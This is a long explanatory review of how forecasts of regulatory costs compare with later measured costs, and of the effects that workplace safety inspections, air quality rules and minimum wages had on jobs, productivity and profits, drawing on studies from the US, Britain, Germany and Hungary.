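The earliest surveys mostly found that forecasts were too high. In 1980, the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of spending on pollution-control equipment with the spending that whole industries reported. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent below the reported figure to 156 percent above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. But the spending data covered all pollution control, so the firm couldn't tell how much any single rule had cost. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress,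 examined OSHA rules in 1995. It concluded that firms had spent considerably less than forecast because OSHA had concentrated on conventional equipment and overlooked newer methods. Hospitals, however, spent slightly more than forecast to limit workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise equipment.

Goodstein and Hodges (1997) had the most sweeping result: all 12 forecasts they examined were too high, and 11 were more than twice the later cost. However, some of their "later costs" were only newer forecasts. They also relied partly on industry forecasts, which companies have reason to inflate, so their result is better evidence about companies' forecasts than about agencies'.

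Later surveys give a more mixed picture. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, summarises several of them, including a 2005 report by the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews rules for the White House, and a British government study from 2006. Here they are beside the two surveys from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington:

| Survey | Too high | About right | Too low |
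|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British government study | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Morgenstern, cost comparisons only | 10 | 0 | 2 |

These results aren't independent. For example, nine of the studies in the White House survey came from a later version of the study by Harrington and colleagues. Dutch forecasts were more accurate than those of any country in the table. Officials in the Netherlands forecast that eight environmental rules would cost slightly more than €12 billion in total, which was only 13 percent too high. The researchers who reported this credited good national statistics.

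Morgenstern's survey contains 34 comparisons from nine new case studies, and he finds a slight tendency for forecasts to overestimate both costs and benefits. Only 12 of the comparisons concern costs. Ten of those forecasts were too high, but they come from just three case studies. Five are for household appliance energy standards, and four are for a single sewage works loan programme in different states. The appliance study also credits the standards with all technical progress beyond the forecast, some of which might have happened anyway. Of the 22 benefit forecasts, ten were too high, six were too low and six were accurate. For one of the benefit forecasts that were too high, a researcher found no sign that the rule, a federal one for egg farms, had reduced salmonella infections.

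Fraas and colleagues were stricter about what evidence they accepted. They reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules and found evidence on total cost for only three of the rules. EPA's forecast was probably too high for two of them and accurate for the other. For unit costs, they found four probable overestimates and two probable underestimates, often for only some of the firms or states involved. They drew no general conclusion about whether EPA's forecasts run high or low. Fraas's coauthors Kopits and Wolverton worked at EPA and had written three of the 28 studies, so the review isn't fully independent.

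For ten of the 13 rules studied, firms complied differently than EPA had expected. Forecasts that count only the cost of added equipment miss such choices. EPA thought most car factories would install equipment to capture paint fumes, for example, but the carmakers changed the paint. They could negotiate with a supplier on behalf of all their plants at once, which reduced the cost further. EPA also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet emission standards, but they rebuilt only 6 percent, perhaps because they preferred to accept higher running costs for longer. Electricity companies whose prices were set by state regulators bought more expensive equipment than expected, because they could recover the cost from customers.

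Recent work hasn't settled how forecasts compare with later costs. The Federal Reserve (2025) notes that later evaluations often measure costs more accurately than forecasts do, and suggests using those evaluations to set limits on the total cost of each agency's rules. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (2025) cites forecasts that were too high and others that were too low, and adds that there is little evidence of rules that cost less than expected and also delivered more than expected. The five appliance standards are a possible exception, because Morgenstern lists all of them as cheaper and more effective than forecast.

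### Can most forecasts be too high without being biased?

Simpson argues that it doesn't follow from these tallies that officials should lower their forecasts. Forecasts are biased, in the statistical sense, if their errors don't average out to zero over many cases. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million. The average is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts $100 million every time is unbiased, even though its forecast is too high nine times out of ten.

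Real costs may well have this lopsided pattern. The total cost of a rule is the unit cost multiplied by the number of plants or products, and when both are uncertain, both will occasionally be large. Simpson calculates that if each is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum, 59 percent of the totals will be below the average. Innovation could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap solution but occasionally fail to and face very high costs.

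Researchers also often divide the forecast by the later cost and average the results, which is misleading for a different reason. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of 100 for each of two rules, and one turns out to cost 50 and the other 200. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, with an average of 1.25, so the agency appears to have overestimated costs by a quarter. But the rules cost 125 on average, so the agency in fact underestimated them. This happens because the ratio can grow without limit when a rule turns out to be very cheap, but can never fall below zero, no matter how expensive the rule is.

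Simpson proposes another test, which fits a straight line through pairs of forecasts and later costs:

later cost = a + b × forecast

If forecasts are unbiased, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Simpson found usable figures for only 18 rules, eight of them Dutch and one from EPA. He estimated b at 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and a was not statistically distinguishable from 0. The test therefore found no evidence of bias, but values of b from about 0.8 to 1.1 would also fit the data, so forecasts could still be moderately too high. A later version of the paper, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns that failing to find bias in such limited data is not a strong argument that there is none.

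Individual forecasts were often very poor, whatever their average. The ratio of forecast to later cost ranged from 0.2 to 11, so later costs ranged from about five times the forecast to less than a tenth of it. Simpson thinks this inaccuracy matters more than any bias. The statistical argument also doesn't excuse agencies that deliberately estimate the maximum cost, since their forecasts are meant to be too high.

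### Which rules get studied

All of these surveys depend on which rules researchers were able to study. Power companies have to report detailed data on each of their boilers, so 14 of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about programmes for power stations. Tradable permits are also easier to study because they have a public price, and economists tend to be especially interested in them. Tradable permits and other market-based rules, such as road tolls, make up a tiny share of all regulation but eight of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues examined. The forecast of unit cost was too high for seven of those eight. Among the other 17 rules, five forecasts were too high, six were accurate and six were too low. The apparent tendency to overestimate unit costs therefore comes entirely from the market-based rules.

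The results also depend on which rules the surveys include. Harrington and colleagues left out a rule requiring an extra brake light on cars because it concerned neither the environment nor the workplace. That rule cost about twice as much as forecast. No survey includes rules that never took effect. If an agency drops a rule because its forecast cost is too high, nobody will find out whether it would have been affordable, so the surveys may miss some of the worst overestimates.

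Morgenstern originally wanted to avoid biased case selection by examining whole classes of rules, but the data weren't good enough, so the project chose its cases mainly through competitions for research proposals. He recommends that future studies pick major rules at random. Fraas and colleagues want agencies to plan a later study of a rule's effects when they adopt it, including what data to collect and how to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

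## Jobs and profits after safety and environmental rules

Researchers study how a rule affects jobs and closures by comparing firms that it affected with similar firms that it didn't. The comparison is most convincing when firms are assigned to the two groups at random, but governments rarely apply rules that way. California came close between 1996 and 2006, when its workplace safety agency randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection.

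### Random safety inspections

Inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint. These workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, even without an inspection, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. Selecting workplaces at random avoids both problems. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that the agency hadn't chosen. Each pair came from the same industry and part of California.

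Inspectors often make firms keep better injury records, which can look like a rise in injuries, so the researchers counted insurance claims instead. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms, relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The true reductions could be as small as 2 and 8 percent and still fit the 95 percent confidence intervals. The improvement lasted at least five years. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress with the same title, also described how the inspected firms' business changed relative to the others:

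| | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The evidence on jobs is strong, because the confidence interval excludes losses greater than half a percent. The evidence on sales is much weaker, since a fall of 8 percent would also fit the data. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. These are about 18 and 23 firms, too few to show whether inspections affect the likelihood of closure.

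The study didn't measure profits or what firms spent to make their workplaces safer. Levine calculates that an inspection saved the average firm and its insurer about $6,600 a year in claims. He also gives a much larger saving of $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but this relies on executives' survey estimates of the indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production.

The experiment was also less random than the title implies. The agency selected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it had selected them from, so they had to build their own comparison group from uninspected firms. This group might include firms that the agency had selected but inspectors then skipped. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rates the evidence as moderate. It also notes that injuries and employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections,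 which makes a large error less likely.

Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the study tests the effect of inspection, not of a new standard. Levine argues that the results are still evidence about the rules, because if the rules were expensive and did little for safety, firms that inspectors forced to comply should have grown more slowly. This is reasonable for requirements that firms neglect until an inspector comes, but not for those they meet anyway, which cost both groups the same. The study also can't show what would happen if a new standard required firms to rebuild their plants.

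### Air quality rules in Los Angeles

Air quality rules are stricter in some places than in others, which lets researchers test the effects of new standards. During the 1980s, the regulator for the Los Angeles area added some of the strictest rules in the United States to the state and federal ones. In *Environmental regulation and labor demand*, Berman and Bui (2001) compared plants under this regulator with plants in the same industries elsewhere. They used several comparison groups, including counties in Texas and Louisiana, which have many refineries but much less strict rules.

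The rules were expensive, but their estimated effect on jobs was small. A new rule led the average affected plant to invest about $500,000 in pollution control, and a later tightening led it to invest a further $1.9 million. In yearly data, which cover only plants that stayed open, estimates for the whole programme range from 2,600 to 5,400 jobs gained, depending on the comparison group. In data that also cover plants that opened or closed, the estimates range from 9,600 jobs lost to 12,300 gained. None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

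Given the statistical error, the rules could have eliminated as many as 26,000 jobs or created as many as 31,000. The region had about a million manufacturing jobs, so the worst case is a loss of about 2.6 percent. A loss of that size would have mattered to the people involved, but it is far smaller than the public debate suggested.

Factories in the regulated industries cut tens of thousands of jobs in 1990 and 1991, just as many of the rules took effect, and many people blamed the rules. But the federal government was also cutting its defence orders, and southern California had an unusually large aerospace industry. Without aerospace and shipbuilding, the comparison with all other counties shows a loss of about 8,900 jobs. Including them raises the loss to about 34,300, even though the main air quality rule for these industries didn't take effect until January 1993.

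Berman and Bui give three reasons why the true effect was small. First, the rules mostly covered plants with a lot of equipment and few workers, such as refineries. Second, these plants sold to local customers and their competitors had to follow the same rules, so they lost few sales. Third, pollution control created some work, and most of the managers they spoke to thought the new equipment increased their need for labour. All the managers complained about dealing with regulators, but few complained about lost demand.

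Employers who sincerely predict job losses that don't happen may be thinking of the customers they would lose if they alone raised prices, even though the rule also covers their rivals.

*Jobs Versus the Environment* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 1999) looks more closely at the work that compliance creates in paper mills, plastics makers, oil refineries and steel mills. A plant that has to control its pollution may need more workers and equipment to make the same quantity, and its production may become more or less labour-intensive. It may also sell less because its prices are higher. Together, these effects added an average of 1.5 jobs for each extra $1 million of environmental spending, according to a campaign site's summary of the research, the Cry Wolf Project's *Jobs vs. The Environment* (2000). That average is within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that regulation creates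 jobs. The gain in plastics was 6.9 jobs for the same spending.

These estimates relate jobs to what plants reported spending, instead of comparing plants that a rule covered with plants that it didn't. Berman and Bui warn that this can make compliance look too cheap, because plants that can cut pollution at low cost are the most likely to do so voluntarily. Researchers who later extended the method to more industries and years estimated many implausibly large job gains, which they couldn't satisfactorily explain. The average of 1.5 jobs is therefore a poor basis for predicting a new rule's effects, although analysts have often used it that way.

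### Jobs moved and jobs lost

Nationwide estimates are much less reassuring. Under the US Clean Air Act, the federal government checks each year whether every county meets national limits for several pollutants. In counties that fail, a new or expanding plant that emits the pollutant must use the cleanest available methods regardless of cost, and existing plants face closer scrutiny. In other counties, regulators consider the cost. Economists can therefore compare the same industry under strict and lenient rules.

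Greenstone (1998), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, made this comparison for polluting industries. In the version published in 2002, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, relative to the others. The loss in the 1998 version was about 100,000 jobs. This sixfold difference is a reason to treat either total with caution.

Even the higher figure, about 39,000 jobs a year, is small compared with total manufacturing employment. *Jobs and Environmental Regulation* (2022), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives a similar figure of 40,000 a year out of 17 million manufacturing jobs, or about 0.2 percent. Over 15 years, however, the losses would add up to about 3.5 percent.

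The word "relative" matters here, because a job that moves from a strict county to a lenient one looks like a lost job. The comparison can even count it twice, since one county loses a job and the other gains one. Suppose two counties have 1,000 factory jobs each, and a rule covers only the first:

| What happens | Jobs in the regulated county | Jobs in the other county | Loss according to the comparison | True loss |
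|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 jobs disappear | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 jobs move to the other county | 900 | 1,100 | 200 | 0 |
| 50 jobs disappear and 50 move | 900 | 1,050 | 150 | 50 |
| 100 jobs disappear, and so do 100 at suppliers in the other county | 900 | 900 | 0 | 200 |

The comparison is valid only if the rules don't affect jobs in the other county. Some of Greenstone's 590,000 jobs probably moved, because earlier research cited by Berman and Bui found that polluting plants arrived in counties once those counties met the limits. The figure therefore isn't the number of jobs the country lost because of the Clean Air Act.

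Any jobs that moved from Los Angeles to Texas would also have raised Berman and Bui's estimate of the jobs lost to the Los Angeles rules, yet they found little or no loss. The most likely reason is that the markets differ. A Los Angeles refinery with local customers has little to gain from moving. Greenstone's figures cover polluting industries across the country, and many of their plants could serve the same customers from the next county.

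### What displaced workers lose

When a job moves, a worker who can't move with it still loses it. The total harm to displaced workers depends on how quickly they find new jobs and whether those jobs pay as well, as well as on how many lose their jobs, so a few job losses can do more harm than many. To measure this harm, researchers have to follow individual workers instead of counting jobs at plants.

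Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, studied the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, after which 133 counties were over the limit for at least one new pollutant. He used confidential census records to follow people who had worked at newly regulated plants, including those who later left. In total they lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings, mostly because they were out of work for a time or earned less in their next job.

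Average earnings fell by more than 5 percent in the three years after the change and began to recover only after about five years, according to *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016), a summary by the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA) in Germany. Over time, the average worker lost the equivalent of 20 percent of their earnings before the change. This average includes many people who lost nothing. In an earlier version of the paper (2012), Walker found no discernible change for workers who stayed with their firm, but large and lasting losses for those who left. Some of this difference might be because firms dismissed their least productive workers first.

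Research on displaced workers in general suggests that a small share of workers could bear most of the losses. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute that is often critical of regulation, cites estimates that people who are displaced lose 1.4 years of earnings when unemployment is low and 2.8 years when it is high. If Walker's 20 percent is a share of one year's pay, and displaced workers lost 1.4 years' pay while everyone else lost nothing, displacing one worker in seven would be enough to produce his average.

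An industry's average wage would hardly reflect the losses of workers who leave, because they drop out of the industry's figures while those who stay earn what they did before. Total employment in an industry can likewise fall by only 1 or 2 percent while a few towns lose their main employer. Legal Planet reports that a trading programme for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, reduced manufacturing jobs by 1.3 percent overall but by 5 percent in high-emission industries.

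The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, predicted that the 1990 amendments would eliminate between 200,000 and 2 million jobs, according to *Environmental Regulation and Jobs*, published by NJFAC, a group that campaigns for full employment. Walker's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses would come to $27,000 each for 200,000 workers, which is plausible for people who have lost their jobs, but only $2,700 each for 2 million workers, which is far too little. The upper end of the forecast therefore looks much too high, but Walker's figures can't rule out the lower end. They also cover only plants in areas that came under stricter rules, not everything in the amendments.

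The workers' losses were small compared with the benefits. Even in the 2012 version, where Walker estimated higher losses, most estimates of the health benefits were about a hundred times the losses. But most of the people who breathed cleaner air were not the people who lost their jobs, and the losses far exceeded what government programmes paid to compensate displaced workers.

### Productivity and profits

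A firm can keep all its workers and still become less efficient. Economists measure this with total factor productivity, or how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

productivity = output ÷ (labour^α × capital^(1−α))

A rule can create jobs at a plant and still raise its owners' costs. Suppose a plant with 100 workers and 100 machines makes 1,000 units a day. A new rule then requires five of the workers and five of the machines for pollution control, so output falls to 950. Productivity has fallen by 5 percent, but nobody has lost a job. If the plant hires five people and buys five machines to restore its output, employment rises and productivity is still about 5 percent lower than before the rule.

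Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, estimated that stricter air quality rules reduced productivity by about 2.6 percent at polluting plants that stayed open. Using nearly 1.2 million yearly plant records from 1972 to 1993, they compared polluting plants in counties that broke the air quality limits, where the stricter rules applied, with polluting plants in other counties and with cleaner plants in the same county. They also followed plants as their county's status changed.

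The true loss was probably larger. The data included each plant's revenue but not how many units it made, so a plant that raised its prices to cover the cost of a rule looked more productive than it was. Plants that closed, which the rules may have hurt most, also dropped out of the data. Correcting for both problems raises the estimated loss to 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars.

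That sum equals 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits in the period, but profits didn't necessarily fall by that much, because customers and workers may have borne part of the loss. None of these studies measures how the loss was divided.

The results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, in which innovation repays the full cost of a rule. However, limits on carbon monoxide seem to have increased productivity, especially at refineries. Berman and Bui's *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (2001) also reports that productivity rose at Los Angeles refineries between 1987 and 1992 while it fell at refineries elsewhere, even though initial compliance with each rule cost $3 million per refinery. Supporters of the hypothesis could also object that regulators in this period usually told plants which equipment to install, which left little room for innovation.

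### Effects that comparisons miss

All these studies estimate the difference between two groups, so they miss anything that happens to both. If a national rule makes steel more expensive, every firm that buys steel pays more, wherever it is. A comparison of strict and lenient counties won't detect this, just as it misses the suppliers' losses in the table above. It also can't show whether displaced workers eventually find jobs in other industries. The OECD notes that economic theory predicts a period of adjustment but no long-run effect on employment.

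Models of the whole economy are meant to include such effects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes many air quality rules, hired the consulting firm NERA in 2012 to review how EPA estimates their effect on jobs. NERA's model showed losses where EPA had claimed small gains. Harrington and colleagues cautioned that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes. These models cover more than comparisons of plants do, but their results depend more on assumptions.

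Comparisons also miss much of the long-run effect of innovation. If engineers in Los Angeles develop a cheaper way to control fumes, plants in Texas can use it too. Costs then fall in both places, so comparing them doesn't show that the Los Angeles rules caused the savings. Cheaper methods may also appear after the study ends. Plants in Los Angeles invested in pollution control only when a rule's deadline arrived, so even a study that begins several years after the rule's adoption could be too early.

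The effects of a rule are hard to measure when no similar companies are exempt from it. Neighbouring states often have different minimum wages, so researchers can compare them, but a rule for frontier AI developers may cover every company above a certain size. The smaller companies it leaves out have different customers and costs, so they are a poor guide to what the large ones would have done without the rule. A regulator could choose at random which developers to audit first, as California did with its inspections. But even with 409 pairs of firms, Levine and colleagues couldn't rule out an 8 percent fall in sales, and a study of the handful of frontier developers would be less precise.

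## Minimum wage studies: predicted job losses and measured effects

Like a safety rule, a minimum wage imposes a cost on firms, and employers often warn that it will destroy jobs. Economists have tested this warning more thoroughly than almost any other prediction about regulation. They can compare places with different wage floors, and governments revise the floors often, in Britain on the advice of a standing commission. The comparison with safety rules works best for rules whose costs grow with a firm's size, since the cost of a wage floor rises with the number of low-paid workers a firm employs.

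### Predictions in Britain and Germany

Britain's first national minimum wage took effect in April 1999, at £3.60 an hour for most adults. Bell and McCurdy (2019) recall in *Minimum Wage 20th anniversary special* that opponents had warned it would eliminate a million jobs or more. Bell and McCurdy don't say who made this forecast or what wage it assumed. The assumed wage matters because a forecast of a million losses would be much less surprising for a minimum of £6 than for one of £3.60.

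*Personnel Today* (2019), a magazine for human resources managers, collected several other warnings that included no numbers. In 1997 the Conservative politician Philip Hammond predicted that a minimum wage at "any effective level" would drive some small businesses into the black economy. *The Economist* wrote that a minimum wage would lead to job losses, and the CBI, the main employers' association, said that even a low one would reduce job opportunities.

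Several critics later changed their minds. Michael Portillo, who had called the policy immoral, ended the Conservatives' commitment to repeal it in 2000 and said it had done "less damage to employment than we feared". *The Economist* conceded that none of the fears had come true. IEA (2019), a free-market research institute, acknowledged that the dire predictions of job losses had been wrong. As chancellor, Hammond proposed raising the minimum wage until it ended low pay. The share of people in work rose from 71.8 percent in April 1999 to 76.1 percent 20 years later, but this can't show the minimum wage's effect, because the share might have risen further without it.

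The German predictions are easier to test because the economists who made them published their assumptions. The most important is the own-wage elasticity:

own-wage elasticity = percentage change in a group's employment ÷ percentage change in its average wage

This elasticity uses only the part of the wage change that the minimum wage causes. If a higher minimum wage raises a group's average pay by 10 percent and reduces the group's employment by 2 percent, the elasticity is −0.2. At −1, the job losses cancel out the pay rises, so the group earns no more in total. Dube (2019), in *Impacts of minimum wages*, a review for the British government, treats job losses as small if the elasticity is between 0 and −0.4, and as large if it is below −0.8.

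Before Germany introduced its first national minimum wage in 2015, several economists predicted that a floor of about €7.50 would destroy at least 800,000 of the roughly 4 million jobs it covered. They assumed an elasticity of about −0.75, meaning that a 1 percent rise in pay would reduce employment by about 0.75 percent. At that elasticity, losing one job in five implies a pay rise of about 27 percent. Three later studies estimated elasticities between −0.3 and +0.17. For the same pay rise, those estimates imply a range from about 320,000 jobs lost to about 180,000 gained.

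The −0.3 figure came from comparing low-paying firms with high-paying ones. Dustmann and colleagues followed individual workers and found that many had moved from low-paying to high-paying firms. Comparing firms therefore counts some jobs as lost when they had only moved. Comparing counties had the same effect in studies of the US Clean Air Act.

Britain's official forecasters were less pessimistic. In 2015 the government announced a much higher wage floor for workers aged 25 and over, the National Living Wage, which was to reach 60 percent of median hourly pay by 2020. The Office for Budget Responsibility assumed an elasticity of −0.4 and predicted 60,000 fewer jobs by 2020, with a range of 20,000 to 110,000. In *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026), the Low Pay Commission, which advises on British minimum wage rates, puts most weight on a later estimate of −0.17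 by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). If the rest of the forecast was right, this would mean about 25,000 fewer jobs, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Wage floor | Predicted job losses | Assumed elasticity | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1999 | A million or more | Not stated | −0.04 over ten years |
| Germany, 2015 | 800,000 or more | About −0.75 | −0.3 to +0.17 |
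| Britain, 2016–2020 | 60,000 | −0.4 | −0.17 to slightly above 0 |

The British forecasters thought the minimum wage was already as high as it could go without harming employment, so they took their elasticity from general studies of how many workers firms want at different wages. After the first target caused little visible job loss, they reduced the elasticity to −0.3.

### How a wage floor can raise employment

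In a perfectly competitive labour market, each worker's pay equals the value of what they add to the firm's output. If the minimum wage is above that value, the firm loses money on the worker and has a reason to dismiss them. But workers can't instantly find an equally good job elsewhere, and many value a short commute or pleasant colleagues. This gives employers some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony.

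An employer with this power has to offer more to attract more people, and usually has to give its existing staff the same raise. Suppose a café faces these choices, with all amounts in pounds per hour:

| Number of workers | Wage needed to attract them | Total wages | Extra cost of the last worker | Value the last worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 15.50 |
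| 3 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 14.50 |
| 4 | 11 | 44 | 14 | 13.50 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 16 | 12.50 |
| 6 | 13 | 78 | 18 | 11.50 |

The café hires three people at £10. A fourth would work for £11 and add £13.50, but the café would also have to pay the other three £1 more, so hiring the fourth would cost £14. Now suppose the government sets a floor of £11. The café must give the first three their raise anyway, so the fourth costs only £11 and is worth hiring. Higher floors have these effects:

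| Wage floor | Workers employed | Left for the owner after wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | £16.50 |
| £11 | 4 | £16.00 |
| £12 | 5 | £12.50 |
| £13 | 4 | £8.00 |
| £15 | 2 | £2.00 |

A wage floor of up to £12 creates jobs at the café. At £13, six people want to work there, but the fifth would bring in less than their wage, so the café employs only four. At £15, it employs fewer people than it did without a floor. The owner is worse off at every level, and so has reason to oppose even a floor that creates jobs.

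Staff turnover can have a similar effect. When a low-paying firm has to raise wages, fewer of its workers leave, so it has fewer vacancies to fill. Other firms then fill fewer of their vacancies with people who already have jobs, and hire more unemployed people. These benefits depend on higher wages. Buying a scrubber or paying for an audit doesn't help a firm attract or keep workers, so the small job losses from wage floors aren't enough to show that losses from such rules would also be small.

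### What the comparisons found

The best-known test began in 1992, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. In 1994 they reported that employment in New Jersey had not fallen relative to employment in Pennsylvania, and might have risen. David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from some of the restaurants and concluded that employment had fallen. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with government payroll data, which again showed little or no loss.

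Evidence from a single border and industry could not settle the question, so later researchers combined many increases. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer (2019) studied 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016. When a state raises its minimum wage from $9 to $10, jobs paying less than $10 should disappear. The number of jobs paying $10 or slightly more should rise by about as much if employers raised the pay for the lower-paid jobs, and by less if they cut some of them. The researchers counted both groups and compared the changes with those in states that had not raised their minimum wages.

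After the minimum wage increases, low-paid workers' wages rose by about 7 percent, and the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. The researchers also looked at jobs that paid far more than the minimum, which a higher minimum shouldn't affect, and found almost no change there either. This check matters because some earlier studies had found large job losses that were mostly among well-paid workers. States that later raised their minimum wages had different employment trends from other states in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and some researchers mistook that difference for an effect of the increases.

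Dube's review covers 48 estimates from several countries, with a median elasticity of −0.16. For studies of broad groups of workers, the median is only −0.04. He helped write the study of 138 increases and some of the others, so his review isn't an independent assessment of them. But there is evidence that journals are more likely to publish studies that find significant job losses, which would make the median exaggerate those losses. An online collection that he and Ben Zipperer maintain now covers 97 studies, 77 of them American, with a median of −0.15 overall and −0.21 for teenagers.

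### Seattle, part-time workers and recessions

The most prominent contrary evidence comes from Seattle. Jardim and colleagues (2018) studied the city's minimum wage increase to $13 an hour by comparing Seattle with a weighted combination of other parts of Washington state. The number of jobs paying less than $19 an hour fell sharply in Seattle, which implied an elasticity of about −2.8, meaning that a 3 percent pay rise would eliminate more than 8 percent of jobs. Low-paid workers as a group would then earn less.

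Dube doubts this result because Seattle's economy was booming. Wages were rising much faster than elsewhere in the state, so many jobs may have left the under-$19 group because their pay rose above that level, and the number of better-paid jobs did grow rapidly. In a second study, Jardim and colleagues followed people who already had low-paid jobs. They found almost no effect on whether these people stayed in work and a modest cut in their hours (an elasticity of about −0.16). Both results could be correct if nearly all the losses fell on people who had not yet found their first job. A study of restaurants in Seattle and five other cities found no clear job losses, but restaurants may have hired better-qualified applicants in place of some inexperienced ones.

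Job losses can be small on average but larger in some groups. RAND Europe's *Investigating the Effects of the UK’s National Minimum Wage*, which combined the results of many British studies, found no harm to employment overall but some harm to part-time employees. One of the studies in Dube's review implies an elasticity of about −0.55 for women who worked part-time. RAND Europe also found that young workers became less likely to keep their jobs during the 2008 recession, although the recession may have been the reason. Some researchers found that employers cut hours slightly instead of dismissing people.

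### Who paid for the higher wages

If firms keep their workers and pay them more, someone else has to bear the cost. Draca, Machin and Van Reenen (2011) compared British firms that had paid low wages before the minimum wage took effect in April 1999 with firms that had paid more, and found that profits then fell at the low-paying firms. Care homes, for example, kept most of their staff and accepted lower profits. Public money pays for much of social care, so the homes have little freedom to raise prices.

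Hungary's government raised the minimum wage from 35 to 55 percent of the median full-time wage over two years. Harasztosi and Lindner (2019) estimate that customers paid about 75 percent of the cost through higher prices and owners about 25 percent through lower profits. Employment fell only slightly overall, with an elasticity of about −0.2, but it fell more in manufacturing, where many firms have foreign competitors that don't have to pay the higher wage.

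Workers can also bear some of the cost in ways that don't appear in employment figures. The Low Pay Commission has heard of employers that withdrew paid breaks and extra pay for some shifts, or expected staff to work harder. It also cites an American study by Davies, Park and Stansbury (2024), who found that a higher minimum wage led to a large increase in workplace injuries, especially from repeated physical strain.

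### Young workers in Britain since 2024

Britain has recently raised the minimum wage for its youngest workers much faster than in the policy's early years. The minimum for people aged 18 to 20 rose by 16.3 percent in April 2025, to £10.00, and by another 8.5 percent a year later. ABC Money's *Employer cost of minimum wage staff rises 20%, and 31% for 18-20s* (2026) reports a calculation by the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, that a full-time worker of this age will cost 31 percent more in 2027 than in 2024. Prices will have risen by about 10 percent over the same period. Employers' tax contributions have also gone up, but they don't apply to minimum-wage workers this young, so the whole increase comes from the wage floor.

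The youth labour market has meanwhile become much weaker. By the middle of 2026, youth unemployment was at an 11-year high, according to the Work Foundation's *Private sector pay falls as youth unemployment reaches an 11-year high* (2026), and more than a million young people were neither working nor studying. The timing fits the critics' warnings. Researchers at the IFS think a weak economy can't fully explain the decline, because young people have done worse than adult unemployment would suggest. The higher youth minimum wage could be responsible, but so could worse mental health or the spread of AI, and the IFS says the data can't settle the question. The Low Pay Commission also found too little evidence to blame the minimum wage.

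Fewer people now answer the official survey of employment, which has made it harder to estimate the effects of recent increases. Researchers also often measure total employment, which can hide a fall in the vacancies that young people depend on. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimate that California's $20 minimum for fast-food workers reduced employment by about 3 percent. Hamdi and Sovich (2025) find that employment rose, even though restaurants hired fewer people, because fewer workers left. If Hamdi and Sovich are right, the higher wage helped people who already had these jobs and made it harder for newcomers to get one.

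The Resolution Foundation's *Targeted subsidies, rather than wasteful tax breaks, are needed* reports that reversing the recent increases in the youth minimum wage would have only a limited effect on employment. But its researchers warn in *Take a chance on me* (2026) that further increases could do more harm while the labour market is weak. The government had planned to bring the youth rate up to the adult rate, which would have required an increase of roughly 10 percent in April 2027. Instead, it chose to raise both rates by 3.9 percent, which takes the adult rate to £13.21. Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, supports the pause because nobody can yet say whether the minimum wage is to blame, and he thinks the risk isn't worth taking.

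### Higher floors

The evidence that job losses are small comes mostly from moderate minimum wages. The 138 American increases raised the minimum to at most 59 percent of the median wage, while the British target is now two-thirds. But Godoy and Reich (2019) found no clear job losses over four years in low-wage American counties where the minimum reached as much as 81 percent of the local median. In South Korea, by contrast, the minimum rose from 52 to 62 percent of the median full-time wage between 2017 and 2019, and the OECD reported that employment growth slowed despite government help for small firms.

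Job losses may also take longer to appear than most studies cover. The IEA cites an estimate that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduces restaurant employment by 1 percent in the first year but by 4 percent in the long run, as less efficient restaurants close and new ones use more machinery. Alan Manning found no delayed loss in Britain between 1997 and 2007, but the minimum wage was then only about half the median wage.

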